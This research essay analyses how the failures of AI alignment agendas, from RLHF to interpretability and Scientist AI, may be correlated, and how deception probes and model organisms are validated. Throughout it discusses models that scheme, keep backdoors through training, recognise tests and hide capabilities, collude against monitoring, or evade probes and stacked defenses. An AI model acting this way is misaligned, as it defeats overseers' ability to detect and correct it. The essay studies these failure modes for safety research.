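# Hidden correlations among AI alignment research agendas

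## What it would mean for alignment agendas to be independent

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue what their developers and users intend, rather than some other aim that happened to earn good scores in training. Nobody has a complete solution, and researchers disagree about what one would look like. The field has split into many alignment agendas. Each agenda is a line of research with its own account of how it would help make advanced AI safe.

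The largest agenda by far is the one that AI companies apply to their own products. Developers train a large neural network to predict text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people then compare the network's answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to imitate their preferences, and further training pushes the first network toward answers that the reward model scores highly. Sometimes another AI compares the answers instead, using a written set of principles. Developers then evaluate the result mainly with behavioral tests, which examine only what a model outputs or does. The mainstream alignment methods consist of this training on human or AI feedback and this kind of testing. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that RLHF assumes that human raters recognize good performance when they see it and that the reward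 model faithfully represents their preferences.

Opinions differ on how well this is going. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a blog post, is fairly hopeful. It says that models have become more aligned on several measures as they became more capable, but that this improvement has not kept pace with the rising stakes. The post offers all of this as intuition, which is why its title calls the graphs fake. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, Arb Research's yearly survey of the field, lists what the mainstream approach has to assume: that the relevant capabilities are harder to reach than alignment, that the network learns roughly human concepts, and that it is hard for a model to deceive its overseers without practice. The reviewers worded these assumptions themselves, somewhat teasingly, and few developers would endorse all of them.

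Much depends on the assumption about deception. In deceptive alignment, which many researchers call scheming, a model has aims its developers did not want and behaves well because good behavior gets it through training and testing. Feedback training acts on outputs, so it has nothing to correct in a model that produces the outputs its raters want, and that model's test results look like those of an honest one. Dung and Mai cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues on a model with a backdoor, which made it misbehave only when its prompt contained a certain trigger. RLHF, fine-tuning on helpful and honest outputs, and adversarial training could together fail to remove the backdoor. Because the model did not come to deceive on its own, the experiment is evidence about whether training can remove hidden misbehavior, but it provides little evidence about how often such misbehavior arises.

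Testing has a similar problem. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors, describes such behaviors as a major challenge to safety testing in practice. A model that recognizes a test may understate its dangerous capabilities or conceal its misalignment.

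### Four agendas outside the mainstream

Interpretability researchers look inside the network. Its weights are the numbers set by training, and its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. White-box methods read or change either. Some researchers try to reverse-engineer a model's internal algorithm piece by piece. Others look for information that a model has but does not reveal in its output, such as that it is being tested. Unlike mainstream methods, interpretability is meant to provide evidence that does not depend on the model's behavior. A deceptive model can control its output, but researchers hope it has much less control over what its activations reveal. One way this could fail, according to Dung and Mai, is that the behaviors that matter for safety may not correspond to any stable internal representation.

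Formal verification comes from software and hardware engineering, where engineers prove mathematically that a design meets its requirements. In AI safety, the main program is called Guaranteed-Safe AI. It needs a specification, which states precisely what counts as safe behavior, and a world model, which describes how the environment responds to actions. An AI proposes a plan or a piece of code, which is used only if there is a quantitative guarantee that it will meet the specification, provided the world model is right. A proof covers every case that the world model describes, while behavioral tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to run. The proof also holds regardless of the goals of the AI that made the proposal. Arb Research notes that the approach does not require extracting a model's hidden knowledge, but that it has to solve "ontology", roughly the problem of matching the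 terms in a specification to things in the world.

Non-agentic AI is a proposal to build a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. The most detailed version is Scientist AI, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. It would combine a world model that forms theories with an inference engine that answers questions and states its uncertainty. In the long-term plan, developers would train both from scratch to approximate the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to theories given the data. Mainstream training tends to produce an agent and then tries to give it good goals, whereas Scientist AI would have no goals of its own and so would lack the usual reasons to deceive anyone or seek power. Its proponents also want to use it as a guardrail that checks the actions of ordinary agents.

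Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals and concepts are. Its researchers work on decision theory, how to measure optimization, and how a mind forms abstractions. They hope for results that apply to any powerful AI, such as impossibility theorems, conditions that every aligned optimizer has to meet, and eventually designs that stay safe when a system reflects on and changes itself. Mainstream methods yield evidence about current models, which may not carry over if the systems that matter most are built differently. A theorem would still apply to those systems if they satisfied its assumptions.

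### Independence and the chance of joint failure

Someone who doubts that RLHF can cope with a deceptive model may be reassured that four other agendas exist, but how reassured they should be depends on whether the agendas are independent. Here, an agenda fails if it does not produce its promised results in time and in usable form. Two agendas are independent if learning that one has failed does not change the probability that the other fails. These probabilities are degrees of belief, because there is no long record of alignment agendas succeeding and failing from which to estimate them.

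Suppose that two agendas each fail with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between the failures. For two yes-or-no events with the same probability, the correlation is the amount by which the chance of both exceeds p², divided by p(1 − p). Rearranging gives

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

and dividing by p gives the chance that one fails once the other has, which is p + ρ(1 − p). With p = 0.6:

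| Correlation ρ | Chance that both fail | Chance that one fails, given that the other has |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The right-hand column is the relevant one for somebody who has just seen mainstream alignment fail and is looking for remaining options. At a correlation of 0.5, adding a second agenda still helps, but it reduces risk by only half as much as it would if the two agendas were independent.

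The correlation between two agendas can also be negative, and a funder should want it to be, because the two are then less likely to fail together than independent agendas with the same individual odds. For example, some theorists work on goals and agency precisely because they expect later AI to run on a different substrate, where today's interpretability tools would not transfer. A change of substrate would hurt interpretability and make the theorists' work more valuable.

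The assumption of independence matters more as the number of agendas grows. Engineers in nuclear power and other hazardous industries practice defense in depth, which means stacking several protections so that the system stays safe even if some fail. Casper and Mindermann organize their research priorities on this model. Dung and Mai illustrate its appeal with ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is still 0.1, ten times the failure rate of a single technique that fails one time in a hundred. Dung and Mai say they know of no earlier study devoted to which alignment techniques share their failures, and they compare seven techniques against seven conditions for failure.

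Stacked protections differ somewhat from a portfolio of agendas. Several protections can guard one system at once only if they are compatible. Interpretability tools can be used on an RLHF-trained model, but whether Scientist AI could be combined with that kind of training at all is an open empirical question. An agenda that can't be combined with the mainstream may still be useful as a fallback, if there is time to switch to it. The formula covers both uses, but "both fail" means that both layers are breached when protections are stacked, and that there is no working agenda to switch to when one is held as a fallback.

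Software engineers have directly tested how safe it is to assume independence. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, hoping that their bugs will differ. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that when Knight and Leveson tested this idea, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus have since repeated the experiment with 48 programs by AI coding agents, drawn from 23 models and three programming languages, and again found substantial shared failure. In a larger comparison by Nogueira and colleagues, with twelve models and 224 problems, a majority vote among five programs captured less than half of the gain in reliability that independence would have given. The analogy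 to research agendas is loose, because the programs being compared were written to the same specification, whereas a proof about a plan and a reading of a network's activations have little in common on the surface. But the teams in the original experiment also worked separately, and their programs still shared many failures.

Agendas with no method in common can still depend on each other through a premise that neither mentions. Take a premise that holds with probability 0.7. If it holds, each of two agendas fails with probability 0.4, independently of the other. If it does not hold, both fail. Each agenda then fails with probability

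0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.58

and both fail with probability

0.7 × 0.4² + 0.3 = 0.412.

Somebody who knew only the 0.58 and assumed independence would square it and put the probability that both agendas fail at 0.336. The gap between that and the actual joint probability corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. The failure of one agenda is also evidence against the premise. It raises the probability that the premise is false from 0.30 to about 0.52, and the probability that the second agenda fails from 0.58 to 0.71.

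Adding agendas that rest on the same premise does not fix this. The probability that four such agendas all fail is 0.318, compared with 0.113 if they were independent, and adding more never brings it below 0.3. At that point, finding one agenda that does not need the premise, even a rather unpromising one, is worth more than adding a fifth that does. Dung and Mai likewise conclude that a less reliable technique with different failure modes can often deserve more effort than a better one that fails along with the rest.

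### Shared premises, shared validation and shared selection

The hidden premise in the example is a shared premise, meaning a claim that must be true for both agendas to work. A plausible real example is that an advanced AI's concepts can be matched to human ones. Arb Research lists this as an assumption of the mainstream approach. Interpretability seems to need something close to it, since a researcher cannot search a network for "deception" if nothing inside corresponds to the word. The same issue arises in formal verification as the ontology problem, and part of agent foundations research tries to find out when such matching is possible. The agendas do not all need the premise in equally strong form, and researchers trying to solve the matching problem are in a different position from those who assume it won't arise. Still, if matching turned out to be impossible, several agendas would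 be in trouble at once.

Shared validation means that researchers evaluate two agendas with the same tests, so one faulty test misleads everyone about both, even if the agendas are otherwise independent. Suppose each of two methods has an independent 0.5 probability of being useless. A sound test always catches a useless method, but with probability 0.2 the test is faulty and passes everything. If both methods face the same test, the chance that both are useless and both pass is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. With two separate tests whose faults are independent, it is 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. Sharing a test therefore makes developers five times as likely to end up relying on two useless methods, although the methods themselves are no worse.

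There is reason to worry about the tests. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organization FAR.AI of a July meeting of nearly 200 people, lists interpretations that assume the wrong structure, probes that a model learns to evade, evaluations that use a fraction of the computing power of real deployment, and benchmarks on which models have surpassed the expert graders. As listed, these faults each affect a different kind of test, which is fairly good news for independence. Evaluation awareness and the growing use of AI to oversee AI are more troubling because either could spoil many tests at once. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* relays a finding, from many pairs of models, that errors become more correlated as capability rises and that a model acting as judge favors models that resemble it.

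Agendas share selection when the same people decide which ones get funded, taught and published. This affects which agendas exist, but it need not make existing agendas more correlated. If three independent agendas each fail with probability 0.6, the probability that all three fail is 0.216. If a grant committee rejects the third before it starts, the probability that the other two both fail is 0.36. Studying those two would not reveal the loss of the third. Selection can also create the other kinds of dependence if reviewers prefer proposals that start from premises they accept or report results on tests they know.

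### The Shallow Review as a dataset

Asking these questions about real agendas requires a list detailed enough to compare them, and Arb Research's review can serve as one. The 2025 edition, the third, covers the year to 30 November 2025 and sorts about 800 links into some 70 agendas. The 2024 edition had about 300 links and the 2023 edition about 200. The team attributes the increase to both growth in the field and a more thorough search.

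The review's website explains the procedure on its *Methodology* page. The team gathered preprints with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, posts from the Alignment Forum and the AI section of LessWrong (two discussion sites where much of this work first appears), and the link collections of several newsletter writers. That came to more than 3,000 candidate links. A language model filtered and sorted them but left systematic gaps, so the team went through the links again by hand. Ten friends in the field reviewed a draft of about 80 pages, and the team then asked 50 technical researchers to quickly check the parts they knew.

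A full entry has a one-sentence summary and a "theory of change", which is an account of how the agenda's success would make AI safer. It describes the broad approach (engineering, behavioral, cognitive, or mathematical and philosophical) and the "target case", meaning the level of alignment difficulty the agenda is aimed at. It also lists related agendas, some researchers' names, published critiques, funders, a rough staffing estimate, the year's outputs, and which core alignment problems the agenda might solve, using the list in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems*. Many entries are incomplete; the one for agent foundations, for example, lists no funder or staffing estimate.

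The useful fields for studying dependence are the theory of change, the funders and the critiques, and they vary in quality. The reviewers say that they are specialists in almost none of the areas, spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. They also say that they mostly captured work already clear enough to write a paper about. They call their coverage of critiques "likely severely lacking", so an agenda with no listed critics may have critics the team did not find. The boundaries between agendas are also imprecise. The reviewers say that an agenda may be defined by similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators", and dividing the field differently would give different counts of what is shared.

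At least one entry contained worse errors. A commenter from AE Studio reported that the company's entry listed three outputs with working links but invented titles, and that the only critique listed did not exist. The entry now shows the real titles. The commenter could not say whether other entries had the same problem. The team says that people wrote the whole review and used language models only for limited tasks under close supervision. Any single title or name from the dataset therefore needs checking against the original, though patterns across dozens of entries are more reliable.

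Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded the review and is listed in it as a funder of many of the agendas. Shared selection may therefore have shaped both the field and the review's account of it, and an agenda that never found a funder or a publisher would probably be missing from both. This overlap is not a sign that the entries are biased.

The 2025 edition appears to be the latest as of early December 2026. A successor on the same schedule would cover the year to the end of November 2026, so it would barely be due, and the team says it is considering replacing the annual post with a continuously updated one. The entries are about a year old, and the team estimates that the field is growing by around 20% a year.

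## A table of techniques and the conditions under which each fails

There is no track record for estimating the correlation between two agendas, so Dung and Mai ask under what conditions each technique would fail, then look for conditions that several techniques share. They posted the analysis in October 2025, and it appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of IASEAI '26, the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

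Three of the seven techniques train a model on feedback. RLHF uses human raters, a second technique replaces them with an AI evaluator, and weak-to-strong generalization uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform the supervisor. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, trains those AIs on the combined result, and repeats the process. Representation engineering finds directions in a network's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjusts them to change the model's behavior. The last technique is Scientist AI, a non-agentic design.

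The table includes representation engineering and Scientist AI as examples of two of the four agendas outside the mainstream, but it has no rows for the other two, formal verification and agent foundations. Dung and Mai do note that a mathematical guarantee would not rule out failure, because the formal definition of safety could be too narrow or the guaranteed system could perform too poorly for anyone to use it.

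### The seven conditions and the scores

A technique is prone to a condition if, under that condition, there is a non-negligible chance that it fails to provide safety. The seven conditions, with shorter names than the originals, are:

- Safety tax: developers are unwilling or unable to pay what safety costs, usually in lost performance. Building only 2010-level AI would be safe, but the tax would be so high that many developers would refuse to pay it.
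- Capability jump: AI becomes extremely capable, or its capabilities advance very fast or in sudden leaps.
- Early deception: strong tendencies toward deceptive alignment emerge early in a model's development.
- Collusion: AI systems cooperate to defeat an arrangement in which some of them monitor or train others.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly. Betley and colleagues produced this effect by fine-tuning models to write insecure code.
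- Hard evaluation: judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Bad generalization: a model carries its alignment training over to new situations in a dangerous way, for example by behaving well only in situations that resemble training.

The published scores are as follows.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability jump | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalization |
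|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | safe | prone | prone | safe | prone | prone | prone |
| AI feedback | safe | prone | prone | prone | prone | prone | prone |
| Weak-to-strong | safe | prone | prone | prone | prone | prone | prone |
| Debate | unclear | prone | safe | prone | prone | prone | prone |
| Representation engineering | safe | safe | prone | safe | safe | safe | prone |
| Scientist AI | prone | unclear | safe | unclear | safe | safe | safe |
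| Iterated amplification | prone | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | prone |

A short argument supports each mark, in some cases along with an experiment or theorem. RLHF is vulnerable to capability jumps because people cannot give accurate feedback on work far beyond their own skill. For example, they may want to reward only true statements but be unable to tell which ones are true. RLHF is safe from collusion because the feedback comes from many people rather than from another AI. Debate is safe from early deception because, under idealized assumptions, honest debaters can win. But at some level of capability, a human judge would presumably lose track of the argument. Scientist AI is safe from early deception because deceiving someone arguably requires agency. But for the foreseeable future it would probably be much less capable than ordinary models, and developers would be tempted to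 use those instead.

Some marks are closer to guesses. The original experiments on emergent misalignment mostly used OpenAI models, and the public does not know whether OpenAI trained them with AI feedback. Dung and Mai mark AI feedback as prone to this failure because it changes the model much as RLHF does. That is plausible, but it means they partly inferred the shared failures from the similarity of the methods. They call the whole analysis highly exploratory and do not consider their list of conditions complete.

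The table also conflicts with the accompanying text in several places. In the text, Dung and Mai write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion among AIs working on different subtasks, but in the table they mark it safe from both. They later name debate and Scientist AI as the only techniques that early deception might not defeat, which suggests that the text gives their actual view. For Scientist AI, they call capability jumps a failure mode in the text but "unclear" in the table. For representation engineering, the table is better supported. One sentence in their discussion limits its weaknesses to early deception, but elsewhere they call bad generalization a key failure mode for it and say all but one of the techniques share that problem. The preprint contains the same discrepancies, so they predate publication.

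### Measuring the overlap

Dung and Mai compare the rows informally. A simple way to put a number on the comparison is to divide the conditions to which both techniques are prone by the conditions to which at least one is prone. With "unclear" marks left out, some of the results are:

| Pair | Shared conditions | All conditions of the pair | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback and weak-to-strong | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
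| RLHF and AI feedback | 5 | 6 | 0.83 |
| RLHF and debate | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Scientist AI and iterated amplification | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| RLHF and representation engineering | 2 | 5 | 0.40 |
| Debate and representation engineering | 1 | 6 | 0.17 |
| RLHF and Scientist AI | 0 | 6 | 0.00 |

The three feedback methods seem to fail under nearly the same conditions, while the techniques representing interpretability and non-agentic AI seem to fail under different ones. Dung and Mai recommend finding out whether debate and representation engineering can work together, because their failure conditions overlap little. As far as they know, nobody has yet built debate into a highly capable general model.

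The disagreements between the table and the text change how much some techniques overlap. Iterated amplification shares one failure condition out of seven with AI feedback according to the table, but three according to the text. If capability jumps count as a failure condition for Scientist AI, its overlap with RLHF rises from zero to one in six.

RLHF and representation engineering have an overlap of 0.40, but this ratio doesn't measure the correlation between their failures or show that both conditions that threaten representation engineering also threaten RLHF. Suppose that each condition holds independently with probability 0.1, and that a technique fails whenever at least one of its conditions holds. RLHF then fails with probability 0.41 and representation engineering with probability 0.19. The probability that both fail is also 0.19, compared with the 0.08 we would get by multiplying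 the two figures. Adding representation engineering to RLHF therefore cuts the risk by more than half, but adding RLHF to representation engineering doesn't reduce it, at least for these seven conditions.

The conditions may also be correlated with each other. Developers racing one another are less willing to accept a safety tax and more likely to produce a capability jump. The first condition would stop anyone from using Scientist AI and the second would defeat RLHF, so a race could make both techniques fail even though their rows share no definite mark.

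### An adversary that can choose the conditions

Dung and Mai take their version of defense in depth from safety engineering, which deals mostly with accidents. One objection to using it here is that a misaligned AI, if capable enough, could search for behavior that gets past every defense at once, so that even defenses with nothing in common would fail together. The table lists deception and collusion as separate conditions, but a deceptive model could cause some of the others itself, for instance by deliberately producing work that is hard to evaluate.

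The usual reply is that the adversary first has to know what the defenses are. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) answer a similar objection about computer networks, where many specialists thought probability had no place in studying deliberate attacks. They point out that an attacker acts on purpose but with limited knowledge of the system, and that the defender is uncertain about the attacker too. How much redundancy helps depends on the attack. Breaking into thirteen servers with different passwords takes about thirteen times the effort of breaking into one, but if the same software flaw opens a back door in every server, breaking into the other twelve takes almost no extra effort.

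They also adapt a formula from research on software reliability. Let θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) be the probabilities that defenses A and B miss a particular attack x, and let Q_A and Q_B be the averages of those probabilities over all the attacks that might come. If the two defenses fail independently on any given attack, then

P(both miss) = Q_A Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if defenses A and B tend to miss the same attacks, and negative if each catches the attacks the other misses.

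Suppose that defense A misses 90% of one type of attack and 10% of another, that defense B does the reverse, and that the two types are equally common. Each defense alone misses half of all attacks, but together they miss only 9%. Full knowledge of both defenses would not help an attacker, since one of them catches 90% of each type. Now suppose that 2% of attacks are of a third type, which each defense misses 90% of the time. The chance that both miss a random attack rises only to about 10%, still well below the 26% expected if their misses were independent. But an attacker who knows about the third type can use it exclusively and succeed 81% of the time.

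The objection is right that averages can mislead, since two defenses can look better than independent on ordinary cases and still offer little protection against an informed adversary. The reply is also right, as long as the adversary has not found the third type. Alignment researchers publish most of their methods online, where they can end up in training data, so an agenda's general approach is unlikely to stay secret from a model. A developer can more easily hide which probes it runs and at what thresholds. There may be a range of capability in which a model is dangerous but cannot yet work out how to defeat every defense, and diverse defenses are worth having in that range.

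Using different mechanisms can help even when nobody is trying to defeat them. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found that two AI judges that each missed 10.5% of harmful agent actions both missed the same 5.2%, compared with 1.1% if their errors had been independent. When a rule-based filter was paired with a judge, their errors were close to independent.

### How anyone would know that a technique had worked

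Dung and Mai ask when a technique fails, but not how its developers would find out. They exclude safety evaluations to keep the analysis focused. As a result, they don't account for techniques being validated by the same evaluations, which makes some techniques look more independent than they are.

An eighth column could record whether researchers judge a technique's success by behavioral tests. The three feedback methods clearly belong in it. Representation engineering does too, because although it works on activations, researchers usually judge an intervention by what the model then writes. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, names BeaverTails, AdvBench, HarmBench and ToxiGen as the usual benchmarks for safety interventions, and all of them involve scoring a model's text. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026)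 used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to classify the outputs of steered models, meaning models whose activations the researchers had altered during use. One person checked a sample of the labels, and the Llama model's accuracy against that person was 94%. This is decent evidence that the labels describe the text correctly, but it does not show whether the steering acted on the concept the researchers intended.

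Newer benchmarks test more behaviors. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reviews several, including AxBench, which covers 500 steering targets but checks for side effects only in instruction following and fluency, and SteeringSafety, which checks for unintended changes across nine aspects of safety. Others test robustness under changing conditions or cover 32 languages. These improvements are useful, but the benchmarks still mostly test the model's outputs.

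The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* explains that a change in output need not mean researchers found a meaningful internal representation, because unrelated features of the geometry of the activations could cause it. In one experiment meant to make a model short-sighted, the steered model gave nearly equal probability to short-sighted and far-sighted answers, so the apparent effect may have come from random sampling. The survey recommends examining those probabilities directly and checking whether the supposed representation predicts the concept. The second check does not rely only on behavior, so representation engineering belongs in the new column with a qualification.

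Scientist AI belongs there more tentatively. The case for it rests on its design, but developers would still have to show that a particular trained network matches that design and has no goals. Testing the network's answers is the most readily available way to do that, though there may be others.

Counting the new column as a shared weakness raises the overlap with RLHF only slightly. The overlap rises more if the test was also wrong about the technique. Dung and Mai mark representation engineering as safe from capability jumps because they think it detects the circuits that drive a behavior, and as safe from emergent misalignment because it could target that behavior's internal representation. If a behavioral test had passed an intervention that did neither, both marks would change to "prone". Scientist AI's marks for early deception, capability jumps and collusion all depend partly on the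 system actually being non-agentic.

| Overlap with RLHF | As published | With the new column | If the test was also wrong about the technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation engineering | 2 of 5 (0.40) | 3 of 6 (0.50) | 5 of 6 (0.83) |
| Scientist AI | 0 of 6 (0.00) | 1 of 7 (0.14) | 3 of 8 (0.38) |

The right-hand column shows a worst case. Until someone has checked the techniques by other means, a developer can count only on the independence that remains in that column. Scientist AI keeps more than half of its independence from RLHF there, mainly because it would be trained differently, while representation engineering loses most of its independence.

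### Adding up evidence from studies that share assumptions

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes the same problem in combining many studies into a single judgment about a model. Nobody can safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does, so researchers have to measure proxies, such as honesty evaluations, probes of activations, and experiments on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Each result leaves some uncertainty about whether the model is scheming. These uncertainties are correlated because the studies share assumptions, methods and conceptual frameworks, and human reviewers share biases. The overall assessment can therefore be badly overconfident even if no single study contains a mistake.

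Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide some evidence that a model is not scheming but all depend on the same theory of how models behave. They include no numbers, but a simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the chance of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers, and the shared theory is correct with probability 0.8. A model that is not scheming always gets a reassuring result. A scheming model gets a reassuring result half the time if the theory is correct, and every time if it is wrong. A single study would therefore reassure us about a scheming model with probability 0.6. Someone who treated ten reassuring studies as independent would put the remaining chance of scheming at 0.6%. The correct figure is about 17%, and more studies based on the same theory would hardly lower it.

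Some of these dependencies are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same interpretability technique. Comparing studies two at a time, as the overlap calculation above does, can miss others. If two people each toss a fair coin and a third records whether the tosses match, any two results are independent of each other, but together they determine the third. Bowkis and colleagues warn that groups of studies can depend on one another in this way, and that the pattern of dependence can change suddenly. If a model learned to manipulate its own training, for example, every study that assumed it could not would fail at once.

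Relying on a few decisive studies would make the dependencies simpler, but the conclusions would depend heavily on who chose the studies. Bowkis and colleagues also point to a method that engineers have proposed for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The method represents claims and evidence as a network of conditional probabilities, so that an assumption behind several results appears once, linked to each of them. It accounts only for shared assumptions that somebody has noticed and added to the network.

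## How interpretability findings are checked

Interpretability is meant to provide evidence that does not depend on a model's behavior, but most of the available methods for working out what a pattern in the activations means rely on behavior: what the model said, what someone had told it to say, or how its output changed when researchers altered its activations. A tool checked this way might still work where behavior is uninformative, but showing that it does requires separate evidence.

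### Training a deception probe

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. The simplest kind is linear. If h is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token (a word or part of a word), the probe's score is

s = w · h + b

Training picks the weights w and the constant b so that dishonest examples score high and honest ones score low. The score is connected to deception only through those examples and their labels.

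*Did you lie?* (2026), by Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute, describes one procedure in enough detail to follow.

| Step | What the researchers do | What they rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Collect examples | Tell the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and stick to it, then ask which country a famous city is in | Instructions and the model's replies |
| Establish its belief | Keep only questions that it answers correctly under a neutral prompt | Its answers in another context |
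| Ask about the lie | Ask whether it lied in its last message, and discard honest examples in which it falsely confesses | Its replies |
| Fit the probe | Train a classifier on the activations at its yes-or-no answer | The labels from the earlier steps |
| Choose settings | Compare layers and types of classifier on other prompted lies | More labeled behavior |
| Set a cutoff | Choose the score that only 1% of ordinary replies exceed | The assumption that ordinary replies are honest |
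| Test | Score the probe on new examples | Labels from instructions and replies |

Every step depends on behavior, including the fitting, where behavior determines what the classifier learns. Small mistakes in these steps can greatly change the results. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the code that set the cutoff for an earlier, widely cited probe, and correcting it lowered that probe's detection rate from at least 96% to 73%.

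A probe can also match its labels perfectly and still track something else. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. If someone trains a probe only on conversations with allies, the true bit and the required answer are identical in every example, so the training data cannot show which one the probe tracks. The two differ only in conversations with rivals, where the required answer is the opposite of the true bit.

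Jayabahu scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. In a Gemma model trained by reward to lie to rivals, the probe trained on ally conversations scored 0.006 at detecting the truth, while a probe trained on both ally and rival conversations scored 1.000 on the same activations. The truth was therefore still readable from the activations, although the first score alone could suggest that the model had learned to hide it or had stopped representing it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt stated the bit outright, so the result doesn't show that the model used this information.

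Published probes have similar problems. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on examples in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one test, the instructions ask for an answer in square brackets, but the correct sum appears in round brackets and a wrong sum in square ones. A probe that tracks obedience instead of truth marks the wrong sum as true and the correct one as false. In the second test, truth conflicts with how likely the text is, and in the third, with the beliefs of a character the model is playing. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test. A new probe, trained on elementary facts plus answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three. Better-chosen labels can therefore reduce the problem, but only for the confusions that somebody thought of.

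### Naming features and planting flaws

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seem to rely less on evidence from the model's behavior. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers call these items features or latents, and hope that each corresponds to one concept. Training needs no labels because it penalizes only inaccurate reconstruction and the use of too many features at once, but it also doesn't show what each feature represents.

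*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) shows how a feature gets its name. The researchers studied an OpenAI model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of replies, each pair containing an aligned and a misaligned reply to the same prompt. They estimated how much each feature had favored the misaligned replies and kept the top 100. They then strengthened or suppressed each of these features and had GPT-5 grade the new replies. The same feature had the strongest effect in this model and in a second one that too readily endorsed users' beliefs. GPT-5 described the web text that most activated this feature as political argument and emotionally charged commentary, and the replies the feature produced as provocative and incendiary. The researchers named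 it the "provocative" feature.

The researchers used behavior twice, when they chose the pairs of replies and when GPT-5 graded the altered ones. The web text is partly separate evidence of meaning, since the model did not write it. The researchers based the name on the outputs, although the web text supported a somewhat different one.

Model organisms are supposed to provide a known answer because researchers planted the flaw, but the researchers still have to check that the planting worked. Cooney and colleagues made theirs by describing a hidden behavior in a system prompt, collecting replies under that prompt, and training the model on those replies without the prompt. One organism assumes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. To test whether it held the belief, they read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and gave it unfamiliar tasks,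 such as translating a sentence into French when the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms acted on the planted belief in 60% of such cases with one base model and 78% with a newer one. The team also surveyed seven families of existing organisms and found limited evidence that most of them believed what they were supposedly lying about.

They also point out a circularity. Showing that a model believes something other than what it says already means detecting a lie, so researchers can build model organisms only with lies that are detectable in at least some setting. Good results on these model organisms are therefore weaker evidence about lies that no existing method can detect.

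### The shortage of labeled deception

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all at Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this shortage of reliable examples is the main obstacle to progress on detecting deception. They are concerned with strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. Developers can measure simpler kinds of misleading behavior, such as flattery, and train against them in the usual ways, but a strategic deceiver might evade those measurements.

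Misleading behavior is not always strategic. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. Seeing how it reacts to a skeptical owner would help distinguish the two. Researchers can vary a model's situation in the same way, but they have not done so for many test cases. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably acting on reflex, and a detector that works on such answers may not work on strategic deception.

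Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is being dishonest. In MASK, a common honesty benchmark, one prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who is hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its posture and steady voice. MASK would label the reply dishonest, although the model seems to have treated the prompt as a writing exercise. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it very often named an AI safety researcher or a machine learning engineer, but it rarely did so for prompts from real users.

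A prompt can also change what the model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, the researchers found it very hard to get it to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. Gemini's answer in the first case may be a sincere mistake, which a researcher could mislabel as a lie because Gemini gives its real name in other conversations.

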